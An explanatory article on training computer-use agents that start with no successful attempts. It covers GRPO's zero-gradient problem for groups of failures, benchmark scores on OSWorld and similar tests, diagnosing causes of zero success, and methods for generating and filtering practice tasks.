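# Training GUI agents on automatically generated tasks when they start with no successes

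## How screen-operating agents are trained and tested

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical user interface. It receives a picture of the screen and responds with a click, a drag or some keystrokes. Many researchers call it a "computer-use agent". Because it needs only the screen, it can in principle use any software a person can, including old or specialised programs that provide no other way for a machine to control them.

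Developers start with a general model that can already read text and images, and train it further on computer tasks. A person or a model has to complete a task before there is anything to copy or reward, so developers get stuck when their model fails every task it is meant to learn. Several research groups therefore have programs or other models write many practice tasks, hoping that the agent can complete some of them and that the skills carry over.

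### One task, from screenshot to reward

Suppose an agent is told to put the total of column B into cell B14 of budget.xlsx and save the file. The first screenshot shows a desktop with the file's icon. The agent writes a line or two of reasoning and then an action, a double-click at the icon's coordinates. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the double-click and takes a new screenshot, which shows the open spreadsheet. The agent clicks on B14, types the formula, and presses Ctrl+S, receiving a new screenshot after each action. LibreOffice, a free office suite common in these tests, may then open a dialog about keeping the Excel format, and the agent has to click the right button before the program saves the file. Finally, the agent issues a special action that declares the task finished.

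The full record of this attempt, with its instruction, screenshots and responses in order, is called a trajectory. *UI-Mate* (Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, 2026), a report on an agent with openly downloadable weights, uses the same definition. Each of that agent's responses may contain several actions, which run one after another with no new screenshot in between. The agent keeps only a limited window of its recent responses, so its input does not grow with the length of the task.

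At the end of a trajectory, a verifier assigns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. In *UI-Mate*, the verifier is a small program that inspects the final state of the machine. In the budget example, it would open the file and read B14. Checking the final state matters because the trajectory can be misleading. If an agent declares itself finished while the dialog is still open, its reward is 0 because the file on disk is unchanged, even though the screen shows the correct total.

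A demonstration is a successful trajectory that an agent imitates. It may come from a person, a stronger model, or the agent's own earlier attempts.

### Three training methods

Imitation training, usually called supervised fine-tuning, splits each demonstration into turns. For each turn, the model receives the same instruction, recent history and current screenshot that the demonstrator had, and training makes the demonstrator's response more probable. A thirty-turn trajectory gives thirty examples. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, turned 93,000 trajectories into 3.1 million examples. Imitation teaches the basics well, such as writing actions in a format the harness can execute and pressing the right button. It gives the model much less practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because the demonstrations contain only the demonstrator's mistakes.

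In rejection sampling, the model attempts the tasks itself, a verifier identifies the successful attempts, and the developer trains the model on those as they would on anyone else's demonstrations. The model then tends to succeed most of the time at things it could previously do only occasionally. If every attempt fails, the developer has no data to train on.

Reinforcement learning also trains on the agent's own attempts, but it uses the failures too. The agent tries the same task several times, and training makes the responses from better attempts more probable and those from worse attempts less probable. The Tencent team uses a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the others in its group. When all attempts in a group end the same way, there is nothing to compare, so the team drops the group. Eight failed attempts at one task therefore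 use eight runs of a virtual computer without changing the model.

Each method normally needs at least one success. Imitation can use a success from another source, but rejection sampling needs the agent's own, and reinforcement learning of this kind needs both a success and a failure on the same task.

### Current practice: imitation, then reinforcement learning

Developers now tend to combine the methods, and *UI-Mate* is a recent, well-documented example. The team first trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, by imitation. To build the training data, the team collected agents' trajectories on a large set of tasks and had a model that can read images list everything each instruction required. They kept a trajectory only if its screenshots and actions gave evidence that every requirement was met. They also added trajectories that people had recorded.

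The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on tasks that each had their own checking program. They put part of the budget toward the kinds of application where the agent's recent success rate was below its average. Among tasks with similar priority for that budget, they preferred those on which recent attempts had both succeeded and failed. An optional component identifies which turns in a trajectory mattered most, using milestones that a teacher model extracts from successful attempts. When a group contains no success, the component switches off and training uses only the outcomes.

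The resulting agent solved 41.0% of the tasks in OSWorkerBench, the team's own set of 100 long office tasks. Its base model, Qwen3.6-27B, already solved about 23% before this training, so the gain was 17.7 percentage points. The result is weak evidence about whether the recipe would help an agent that solves none of the tasks. The team added human recordings because it observed that automated attempts lean towards tasks that current agents can already do.

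### Why human demonstrations are scarce

The web has enormous amounts of text, but hardly anyone records their own clicks with a screenshot for each, so somebody has to produce such recordings on purpose. Jung and colleagues point out that each recording needs a running virtual machine, installed applications and realistic files, which makes collection far more expensive than gathering text. The largest public set of human desktop trajectories they know of, AgentNet, holds 22,500. Most of those stay inside a single application, and the median length is 17 steps.

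The recordings also need editing before a model can use them. According to *UI-Mate*, a screenshot from just before a click may already show the pointer on the button, which reveals where to click. People also do not write down their reasoning as they work, so a teacher model has to add it afterwards. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent World Model in the Wild* that human data is limited by the demonstrator's ability.

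Training on more human data can make an agent worse. When Jung and colleagues trained UI-TARS 7B, a small open agent, on recordings from AgentNet, its success rate on the OSWorld benchmark fell from 26.3% to between 8 and 10%. They attribute the drop to narrow tasks, a lack of tasks that span several applications, and errors by the crowd workers who made the recordings. The same agent reached 45.0% after training on the team's synthetic trajectories, for which a much larger model, Kimi-K2.5, invented the tasks and carried them out.

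The comparison is less even than those figures suggest. Training on synthetic data lasted about 4,800 updates, while training on AgentNet lasted 750. At around 700 updates, the agent trained on the best synthetic mixture scored 30.9%, still far above the agent trained on human data but only a few points above its own starting score. Some of the practice desktops also came from setup files that ship with OSWorld, so the test environment was not entirely unfamiliar. Kimi-K2.5 supplied the trajectories, so the small agent never had to produce a successful attempt of its own.

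### The main tests and the current scores

OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop, including file handling, spreadsheets and system settings. According to the aggregator gentic.news, a revision in July 2025 fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks. The human score usually cited for comparison is 72.4%.

OSWorld 2.0 is a much harder successor to OSWorld, with 108 workflows. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, a workflow takes a human user a median of about 1.6 hours and requires an average of 318 tool calls, compared with roughly 30 in the original. Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints. The strict score counts only workflows where the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the share of checkpoints it passes.

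AndroidWorld moves the same idea to the phone, with 116 tasks in 20 Android apps.

Scores depend on the harness as well as the model, so the table below gives the conditions next to each figure. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score on OSWorld 2.0, for example, rose from 49.3% to 54.8% in the benchmark's own tests when it could send its actions in batches. The frontier scores for OSWorld-Verified are the developers' own, collected by R&D World (2026) in June, and the metric behind the top score comes from Agentpedia. The figures for small open models come from Wizwand's public list, *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*. GPT-6 Astra's time per task on OSWorld 2.0 comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

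| Model | Test | Score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | First-attempt success, average of five runs | R&D World, Agentpedia |
| GPT-5.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 78.7% | Success rate, OpenAI's own run | R&D World |
| UI-Mate-27B | OSWorld-Verified | 77.0% | Success rate, Tencent's own run | *UI-Mate* |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | OSWorld-Verified | 52.3% | Success rate, harness unstated | Wizwand |
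| EvoCUA-8B | OSWorld-Verified | 46.1% | Success rate, harness unstated | Wizwand |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | OSWorld-Verified | 41.8% | Success rate, harness unstated | Wizwand |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.0 | 41.7% strict, 77.9% partial | Anthropic's own run, 500 steps, modified tasks and grading | Steel.dev |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | OSWorld 2.0 | 32.0% strict, 66.9% partial | Meta's own harness, maximum reasoning effort | Steel.dev |
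| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% partial | OpenAI's own run on the offline subset, simulated timing, about 40 minutes per task | OpenAI, Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% strict, 54.8% partial | Official harness, batched actions, 500 steps | Steel.dev |
| Kimi 2.6 | OSWorld 2.0 | 4.6% strict, 22.1% partial | Official harness, single actions, 500 steps | Steel.dev |

The two newest frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, do not yet appear on Steel.dev's OSWorld 2.0 board. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. The previous version scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Vonk (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*. Both tests measure finished work, so factors other than skill with a screen could also have affected the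 scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the release's improvements.

### Where agents still fail every time

Frontier models now complete ordinary desktop tasks of a few dozen steps often enough that a developer training one on such tasks will find plenty of successful attempts to reward. By gentic.news's count, about ten models had passed the human reference score on OSWorld-Verified by June 2026.

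The small models in the table, with eight or nine billion parameters, still fail on roughly half of OSWorld-Verified. Models of this size are the ones that a university group can afford to train and a user can run on a private machine. Their average scores also reveal little about any single task. A model that scores 42% might solve every task about two times in five, or it might solve two fifths of the tasks reliably and never solve the rest. Only in the second case are there tasks on which the developer has no successes to reward.

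Even large models have success rates close to zero on long tasks. Kimi K2.6 scores 73.1% on OSWorld-Verified in Wizwand's list, slightly above the human reference. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, its strict score is 4.6%, or five tasks out of 108. It reached more than a fifth of the checkpoints, but a reward given only for complete success would treat nearly all of that work as failure. Allowing more steps does not necessarily help, since GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

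There is less evidence for unfamiliar software, partly because the public benchmarks rely so much on common programs. *UI-Mate* notes that public training data may not include the conventions of proprietary or company-specific applications. OpenAI also seems to see a gap here. Its *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) names specialised business software as the company's next goal after GPT-6 Astra, and describes working with a maker of contracting software to turn real workflows into training tasks. Wang and colleagues built 341 long tasks on invented personal computers, mixing screen work with typed commands and direct calls to services, and GPT-6 Astra solved about 60% of them. That is well short of mastery, but it would give reinforcement learning many successes to learn from. A small model given a long task in an unfamiliar program may not succeed once in all the attempts its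 developer can pay for.

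## What it means to fail every target task

A target task is one that the developer ultimately wants the agent to do and uses to test it. Suppose a small model attempts such a task 128 times and fails every time. Its true success rate might still be one in a thousand, in which case a little practice could bring the first success, or it might be exactly zero, in which case further attempts by the same model are wasted. "Zero success" therefore means only that the model had no successes in a stated number of attempts, not that success is impossible.

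The number of successes can change with the model, harness, step limit or verifier. The developer also has to decide which attempts to count. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a test of agents on long visual puzzles, counts an attempt as a failure if the agent runs out of time or gives up, but excludes it if the browser or model provider fails. Without such a rule, failures caused by a server outage would be counted against the agent.

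Researchers usually summarise repeated attempts with pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. It can be much higher than the average success rate. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent and gave it four attempts at each of 128 phone tasks it had not practised. Its average success rate was 48.8%, and its pass@4 was 62.5%. It failed all four attempts at the remaining 37.5% of tasks, but that is only weak evidence that it would fail a fifth.

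### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of success on every attempt, and no attempt affects another. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails all 128 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 2.3%. An agent with that success rate would fail all 128 attempts one time in twenty, and a better agent would do so less often. After n straight failures, the bound is approximately 3/n when n is large. Eight straight failures give a bound of 31%, and sixteen give 17%. The developer would need about 3,000 to lower the bound to 0.1%.

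A success rate of 2.3% would be quite useful in training. If the agent tried the task in groups of eight, about one group in six would contain a success.

Developers often work with far fewer than 128 attempts. In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran the small agent UI-TARS-1.5 on each OSWorld task 16 times. They kept the 128 tasks with at least one success for training and left out the other 241. The agent could probably have solved some of those 241 with more attempts, because an agent with a true success rate of 10% on a task still has about a 19% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

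*MobileRL* (2025) describes a stricter filter for phone agents. If every attempt at a task fails for two consecutive passes through the training set, the filter samples the task less often for three more passes and then removes it permanently. This saves computing time, but a short run of failures doesn't justify calling the removed tasks "persistently-unsolvable". *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) reports that discarding tasks based on some initial runs does not suit long GUI tasks.

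Even a very low success rate measures only what a model can do now, not what it could learn with more training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a four-billion-parameter model a family of programming puzzles in an invented language. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures put an upper bound of about 0.02% on its average success rate. Training with ordinary GRPO made no progress, but after a training schedule that began with partial credit, the same model could solve the whole family. These were text puzzles with no screen to operate, but they show that a model can go from zero success before training to near-perfect success afterwards.

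### Why GRPO learns nothing from a group of failures

The advantage is GRPO's score for an attempt relative to the rest of its group. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Attempts above the average get a positive advantage and those below it a negative one.

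*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) contains a real group of this kind. The agent had to change a view in Thunderbird, an email program, and hide one particular button. Five of its eight attempts succeeded. One of the three failures began with the same five actions as a successful attempt, but then hid the whole bar containing the button. The average reward was 5/8, so the formula gives each success an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. Training on this group pushes the agent towards hiding the single button.

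To change the model, GRPO computes a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights. Leaving out details that limit the size of each change, the part that depends on reward is

gradient = (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ × ∇log π(attempt i)

Here G is the number of attempts in the group, and ∇log π(attempt i) is the direction that would make attempt i more probable. If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every rᵢ − r̄ is then 0, so every advantage is 0 and the sum is 0, whatever the agent did in those attempts. Eight successes give the same result, because each reward of 1 minus an average of 1 is 0. Some versions of GRPO do not divide by σ, but the sum is still 0 because the numerator, rᵢ − r̄, is 0.

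The weights may still change for other reasons. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version, and this penalty has its own gradient, but it contains no information about the task. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) used no such penalty, and the update from a group without a correct program was exactly zero. Lu and colleagues subtract a point when the harness cannot read the agent's response. Eight failed attempts can then have different rewards, and training will teach the agent to write readable actions, but not how to do the task.

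The first success in a group makes a large difference. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) counts the pairs of one success and one failure that GRPO can compare. A group of eight with k successes has k × (8 − k) such pairs, so it has none with zero successes, seven with one, and a maximum of 16 with four.

Groups of attempts with nothing to compare are common even in ordinary training. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics, and for more than 35% of the questions, every answer in the group was wrong. At that rate, a developer needs about one and a half times as many questions to fill a batch with useful ones.

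More elaborate reinforcement learning does not necessarily solve the problem. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small model to find a path through a branching graph. They tried a plain variant of GRPO and three methods meant to make better use of rare rewards, but the model's success rate stayed at zero with all four. One of the three methods scores each intermediate step by how much it raises the chance of success, which it estimates from further attempts. When those attempts also all fail, the estimated benefit of every step is zero. All four methods worked on a smaller graph where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

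### What the agent already tries

Whether a group contains a success depends on what the agent already tends to try. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* with a small text game called ColorButton. The model chooses one of two coloured buttons, then one of three, then one of three again, which makes 18 possible sequences, one of which is the passcode. The model finds out only at the end whether the whole sequence was right.

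Before training, the model strongly favoured two sequences, green-blue-red and red-blue-green. When the passcode was green-blue-red, it succeeded on 60% of its attempts from the start, and GRPO with groups of 16 raised this to 100% within eight updates. The researchers then changed the passcode to red-red-green and increased the group size to 256. No attempt succeeded, and the success rate was still zero after eight updates.

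A player pressing buttons at random would almost certainly have found red-red-green in 256 attempts, since the chance of missing one sequence out of 18 that many times is less than one in two million. A player who kept a list of failed sequences would have needed at most 18 attempts. The model kept repeating the sequences it was already likely to produce, and because the failures produced no gradient, the task reward did not move it away from them. The two runs differed in both group size and passcode, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. But the larger group gave the model more chances to find red-red-green, so group size cannot explain the failure. GRPO would need a success before it could teach that passcode, and Gou and colleagues do not conclude that it never could.

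Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, looked for a similar effect in an agent that operates web pages. They used MiniWoB, a collection of short browser exercises such as choosing from a menu or drawing a line. Their main agent had four billion parameters and had already learned from demonstrations. GRPO trains on sampled attempts, in which the agent draws each piece of text at random according to its probabilities, so its attempts vary. The researchers scored the agent on greedy attempts, in which it always takes the most probable next piece of text and so tends to do the same thing every time. They defined headroom as the sampled success rate minus the greedy success rate.

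The researchers measured the agent's greedy and sampled success rates on 119 exercises and picked ten where the sampled rate was higher. On the line-drawing exercise, the agent always failed with greedy decoding but succeeded in 58% of sampled attempts. In the best run, GRPO raised the greedy success rate over the ten exercises from 20% to 42%, a gain of 22 points with a 95% interval of 8 to 40. Five of the six runs improved.

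The same recipe produced no clear gain on a different set of 11 exercises, where greedy decoding already did better than sampling. The best of 18 runs gained 3.6 points, and the interval for that gain started at zero. Gan and colleagues call these exercises largely mastered, although the agent averaged only 49% on them.

A developer who tested only greedy attempts would have recorded zero success on line drawing. But the agent succeeded in 58% of sampled attempts, so nearly every group of eight contains both successes and failures, which makes line drawing an excellent exercise for GRPO. Initial successes do not guarantee improvement, however. The agent solved roughly a third of the other 11 exercises when sampling, and GRPO still did not help.

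The study is limited evidence about GUI agents that start with no successes. It did not test GRPO on exercises without sampled successes, because all ten headroom exercises had some. The main runs also gave the agent each page's text instead of a screenshot. Choosing exercises for their low greedy scores may have inflated the gain a little, because unluckily low scores tend to rise when measured again.

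### A ten-step task

Most target tasks are longer than a MiniWoB exercise, and length alone can make success very rare. If a ten-step task allows no mistakes and the agent gets each step right half the time, it completes the task with probability 0.5¹⁰, or once in 1,024 attempts. With 90% accuracy on each step, it completes the task in about 35% of attempts. The table gives the values in between, along with what a developer would see in 128 attempts or in groups of eight.

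| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Chance that 128 attempts all fail | Groups of eight with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 88% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 46% | 5% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3% | 20% |
| 80% | 10.7% | under 0.001% | 60% |
| 90% | 34.9% | under 0.001% | 97% |

An agent that succeeds at each step of a ten-step task 50% of the time will most likely show no successes in 128 attempts, even though it can do every step. It does not need to improve much to start succeeding, because going from 50% to 70% on each step makes success on the whole task almost thirty times as frequent. This is the main reason to hope that practising on easier tasks will help, since they may use the same steps and small gains on each step multiply.

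Suppose that step seven requires a menu command the agent never tries. The probability of that step is zero, so the agent's chance of completing all ten steps is also zero, however good it becomes at the other nine. If it found the command one time in a hundred, perfecting the other nine steps could raise its success rate on the whole task to 1% at most.

Multiplying the ten rates assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success on one step does not change the chance of success on another. Real attempts break this assumption. An agent may misread the instruction in half its attempts and fail every step, then get every step right in the other half. It completes the task half the time, although its success rate on each step is still 50%. Two steps may also work half the time each but never in the same attempt, so the task always fails.

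An agent can sometimes recover from its mistakes. In *SCUBA* (2025), a test on the business software Salesforce, one agent missed its target several times before it clicked the right spot at step 34. But according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a single wrong action can also take an agent trained by imitation to screens it never saw in training, where it is more likely to go wrong again. Success rates measured on screens from demonstrations may therefore be too optimistic. For both reasons, the ten-step calculation explains how zeros arise, but it is not suited to predicting a real agent's score.

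### Six causes of zero success

An agent can score zero out of 128 because it performs individual steps poorly, because a menu command is missing, or because of faults that have little to do with how well it understands the task. A developer can often tell these causes apart by changing one thing and running the task again.

| Cause | How it affects the ten-step task | Test | Result that points to this cause |
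|---|---|---|---|
| Broken task or checker | A file needed for step four is missing, or the checker rejects a correct result | A person does the task, and the checker examines the result | The person cannot finish, or finishes and still fails |
| Badly formatted actions | The harness cannot read a response, so nothing happens on the screen | Correct the syntax of each response without changing the intended action | The same intended actions now succeed |
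| Poor clicking accuracy | The agent picks the right button but clicks beside it | The agent names its target, and a person clicks on it | Success appears without any other help |
| Too small a step budget | The harness stops the agent after eight steps | Raise the limit | Attempts succeed after the point where they used to stop |
| One missing piece of knowledge | The agent does not know the menu command for step seven | Add that fact to the instruction | Success appears, or the agent at least gets past step seven |
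| Many weak steps | Each step works only half the time | Start from saved points closer and closer to the end | Success rises gradually, with no single barrier |

Faults that show up in the records are a sensible place to start. When the reward is zero, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends first checking whether rewards vary within groups, then inspecting the code that extracts the answer, and then the reward for correct format.

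Broken tasks and faulty checkers are common enough to be worth looking for. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 attempts that five public benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. The checker had rejected an acceptable result in 10.7% of the 150 attempts, and the task was broken in 4.7%. One OSWorld task asked about the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. Such errors may well be more common among tasks with no successes, since impossible tasks always fall into that group and difficult ones only sometimes do.

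A strong agent can replace the person in this test, but its failures are harder to interpret. Before training, Chai and colleagues had a much larger model attempt 128 phone tasks and kept the 83 that it confirmed could be done. Some of the other 45 may have been possible but too hard for that model.

A capable agent can fail every task because of formatting errors. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of a correct intention written with a missing quotation mark, which crashes the program that reads the response. In worse cases, correcting the syntax would not help. When Gan and colleagues set the learning rate too high, their agent fell from 49% to zero on the 11 exercises, and 98% of its episodes ended in invalid output. The agent scored zero because training had damaged its ability to write a usable action, not because the exercises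 were too difficult.

Clicking errors are easy to confuse with errors of understanding. *CUADebug* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed attempts, classifies an error as one of perception if the agent misunderstood what was on the screen, and as one of grounding if it understood the screen but aimed at the wrong place. Grounding is the usual name for turning an intended target into a position on the screen. Some harnesses let the agent choose a control from a list by its identifier instead of giving coordinates. Switching to such a harness is a quick test for grounding errors, but the result is ambiguous because the list may also help the agent understand the page. Having a person click on whatever the agent names avoids that problem.

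When the step limit is shorter than a known solution, it may be the reason an agent fails. Lu and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps in testing, about half the number an OSWorld task typically takes. But if an agent was repeating the same useless click when it reached the limit, a higher limit probably won't help.

Supplying missing information can greatly raise a model's success rate. Gou and colleagues describe eight software repairs that their model attempted ten times each without success. With the same weights, the model succeeded in 79 of 80 attempts when it could read a record of its own earlier work on the repair. The researchers chose these eight because the contrast was sharp, and each record ended with an accepted repair, so the model had far more than a hint. Even so, the result rules out weak execution as the cause of the failures, because the model could carry out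 the repairs once it knew what to do.

The fact a GUI agent is missing often can't be found by looking at the screen. In *SCUBA*, the person who prepared one task had learned a necessary step from a help article. In *Learn from Move*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a dragging task in which the ratio of object movement to mouse movement changes between attempts, so the agent has to find it by experiment each time.

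One missing fact is harder to tell from many weak steps when nobody knows which fact is missing. Checking where attempts fail may not help. In the ten-step task with a 50% success rate on each step, only one attempt in 64 gets through the first six steps. About two out of 128 attempts would reach step seven, and two failures there would not look unusual.

Saved states solve this problem. The developer takes a successful attempt by a person or a stronger agent, saves the whole state of the machine after each step, and starts the weak agent from those points. If the agent gets each step right half the time, it should finish one time in 32 when it starts after step five, one in 16 after step six, and one in eight after step seven. If it can't do step seven but gets the other steps right half the time, it will never finish from any point before that step, but should still finish one time in eight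 when it starts just after it. The developer can also test step seven alone, since an agent that gets it right half the time has a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. Chai and colleagues found that restoring a saved state took about three seconds in both of their test environments, compared with 11 to 16 seconds for replaying ten steps.

They also measured how much an agent's choices vary at a saved state. They sampled eight responses and calculated the probability that two of them, picked at random, would contain different actions. The result is 0 if all eight actions are the same and about 0.57 if they split evenly between two actions. Eight identical wrong actions suggest a fixed habit, like the ColorButton model's repeated use of the same two sequences, and more sampling is unlikely to produce the right action. If the wrong actions vary, more sampling is more likely to find the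 right one, provided the agent has some chance of trying it.

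## How practice tasks are generated and checked before training

A single round of reinforcement learning can use hundreds of practice tasks, which is too many to write by hand. Researchers who use language models to write the tasks spend much of their effort removing bad ones.

### Five properties of a usable task

A generated task is usable if an agent can do it, it is not already complete at the start, it is hard enough for the agent to learn from, it differs from the other tasks, and a program or a judge can check the outcome. Each task in the table is a plausible request about budget.xlsx that fails one of these conditions.

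| Missing property | Task | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can do it | Copy budget.xlsx to the team's shared drive, on a machine with no shared drive | Every attempt fails, so GRPO has nothing to compare |
| Not complete at the start | Make sure the header row is bold, when it already is | An agent that does nothing earns the full reward |
| Hard enough | Open budget.xlsx | Every attempt succeeds, so GRPO again has nothing to compare |
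| Different from the others | Put the total of column C in C14, after the same task for a dozen other columns | The agent practises one formula over and over |
| Checkable outcome | Make the budget look more professional | The reward depends on the judge's taste |

The right difficulty for a practice task depends on the agent. A very weak agent might get its first success from opening a file, a task too easy to teach a strong agent anything. A small model may always fail a task that a frontier model completes half the time.

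Many faults in a task appear only when an agent tries it. Wang and colleagues had the model that wrote their tasks keep notes on what went wrong, and it revised its 40 notes a total of 802 times. One note covers websites that display a success message without storing anything, so no agent can pass a check of the website's database. Another covers tasks that ask the agent to save an item to an existing list, where an old entry can pass the check. The most revised note, with 88 revisions, is about tasks in which the agent should recognise something in a picture, such as a dish. If the instruction also names the dish, the agent can find it with a text search without looking at the picture.

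### Exploring an application before proposing tasks

The easiest way to get tasks is to describe an application to a model and ask it to write some. Because the model hasn't seen the application, it tends to write generic tasks, and some refer to things the application doesn't contain. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoPlay, a system in which a model explores the application before any tasks are written.

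In the first stage, a model explores the application with the sole goal of reaching screens and functions it has not seen. A model then summarises the run in text. Before each new run, the exploring model reads the summaries of all its earlier runs, which steers it towards unvisited parts of the application.

In the second stage, a task-writing model receives the screenshots and actions from one run, together with a guideline about the kind of task to write. One guideline is to write tasks that create, edit or delete things visible in the run. If the run showed a calendar, the model can write a task that involves changing a specific event in it. If the run opened the form for a new event, the model can include details in the task that match the form's fields. Each task starts from the run's initial state, so the existing events are still there for the agent to change.

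Generating tasks from exploration suits an agent with no successes, because an exploration run doesn't require the agent to reach a goal. Even an agent that never finishes a task could find out which menus exist. One run can also yield many tasks, whereas methods based on hindsight relabelling get one instruction from each attempt, written to fit what the agent did.

In *MobileForge*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much exploration broadens the tasks. For a recipe app called Broccoli, they compared 300 tasks that a model wrote from the opening screen alone with 280 that it wrote from exploration records. Deleting recipes made up 27.3% of the tasks from the opening screen, and none involved the shopping list, the meal planner or the settings. With exploration, deletion fell to 1.4%, and the shopping list alone accounted for 11.8%.

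Finding a button during exploration does not show that an agent can complete a task with it. Ramrakhya and colleagues generated 20,000 tasks for 20 Android apps and 10,000 for 13 Ubuntu applications, and had a separate agent attempt them. GPT-4o planned each action and reviewed its effect, a smaller model determined where to click, and a model judge selected the successful attempts. Training agents to imitate those attempts raised their success rates by up to 20.0% on phones and 10.9% on desktops. Reinforcement learning on the generated tasks added another 5.7%.

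The agent that produced the demonstrations was much more capable than the ones that learned from them. On the desktop, it also had an action the trained agents lacked, for complex elements such as spreadsheets. The gains therefore show that the tasks were good enough for collecting demonstrations, but not that an agent with no successes could have learned from its own attempts.

### Adjusting tasks to the agent's recent failures

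A fixed set of tasks suits an agent for only a short time. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACuRL, a system that tests the agent after each round of training and generates tasks to suit it for the next round.

The agent first explores the program freely. It also pages through documents, slides or emails that the researchers collected from the web, without changing them. GPT-5 reads the records and writes a set of very short tasks, which serve only to measure what the agent can do. The agent attempts each one eight times, and what GPT-5 writes next depends on the result:

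- After zero to two successes, it splits the task into simpler ones that each practise a skill the agent needs.
- After three to five, it writes tasks that need the same skills in a different document or for a different purpose.
- After six or more, it adds further skills or makes the task longer.

The agent then trains for 75 updates on 256 new tasks, and the cycle repeats. In the first round for Impress, LibreOffice's slide program, one task was to rename a slide. By the third round, the agent had to draw a connector from the tip of a pyramid to a particular piece of text.

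For an agent with no successes, splitting tasks into shorter pieces is the most important part of task preparation. An agent that gets each step right half the time almost never completes a ten-step task, but it completes a three-step piece about once in eight attempts, so most GRPO groups of eight attempts contain a success. Splitting does not make the agent try a menu command it never uses, but it does reduce the number of other steps that can go wrong before the agent needs that command.

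The small agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B improved from 31.1% to 40.7% on Impress over three rounds. When GPT-5 wrote new tasks each round without seeing the agent's results, the agent reached 36.4%. When the agent kept practising the first round's tasks for the same number of updates, it peaked at 34.2% and then fell to 32.6%. In this one program, writing new tasks each round and matching them to the agent's results each seem to add about four points.

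People reviewed 144 of the generated tasks and found eight invalid. Their instructions were ambiguous or left out necessary information, or the program lacked the function they called for. The other 94% were meaningful and possible to carry out, but the review did not measure whether the agent being trained could do them.

Xue and colleagues tested only agents that already had some success. Their two base models began with average success rates between 6.5% and 51.1% on the six programs. UI-TARS had the lowest starting score, 6.5% on spreadsheets, and the smallest gain, to 9.0%. But the same agent went from 10.8% to 28.0% in KAlgebra, a mathematics program, so a low start did not always mean a small gain.

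The agent also needed outside help to get its tasks, because UI-TARS does not follow written instructions well enough to write them. The other base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, could write its own. One round of training on those tasks raised its Impress score from 27.0% to 29.5%, compared with 30.8% using GPT-5's tasks.

In MobileForge, Liu and colleagues instead keep the tasks an agent fails and give it more help with them. After each attempt, a model judge writes a short hint, which goes into the instruction for the next attempt. In one example, the agent had to name a recording and typed the new name after the old one. The judge's hint was to clear the field first, and the second attempt succeeded. On 200 generated tasks, hints raised the share that Qwen3-VL-8B solved at least once in four attempts from 52.0% to 77.0%.

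The team drops tasks that the agent solved every time from training but keeps those it failed every time. The judge labels each step as reasonable or not, and the agent is trained on the reasonable steps even when the whole attempt failed. The evidence that keeping the failed tasks helps is weak. Including them left the AndroidWorld score at 48.3% and raised the score on MobileWorld, another phone benchmark, from 12 to 15 out of 117 tasks.

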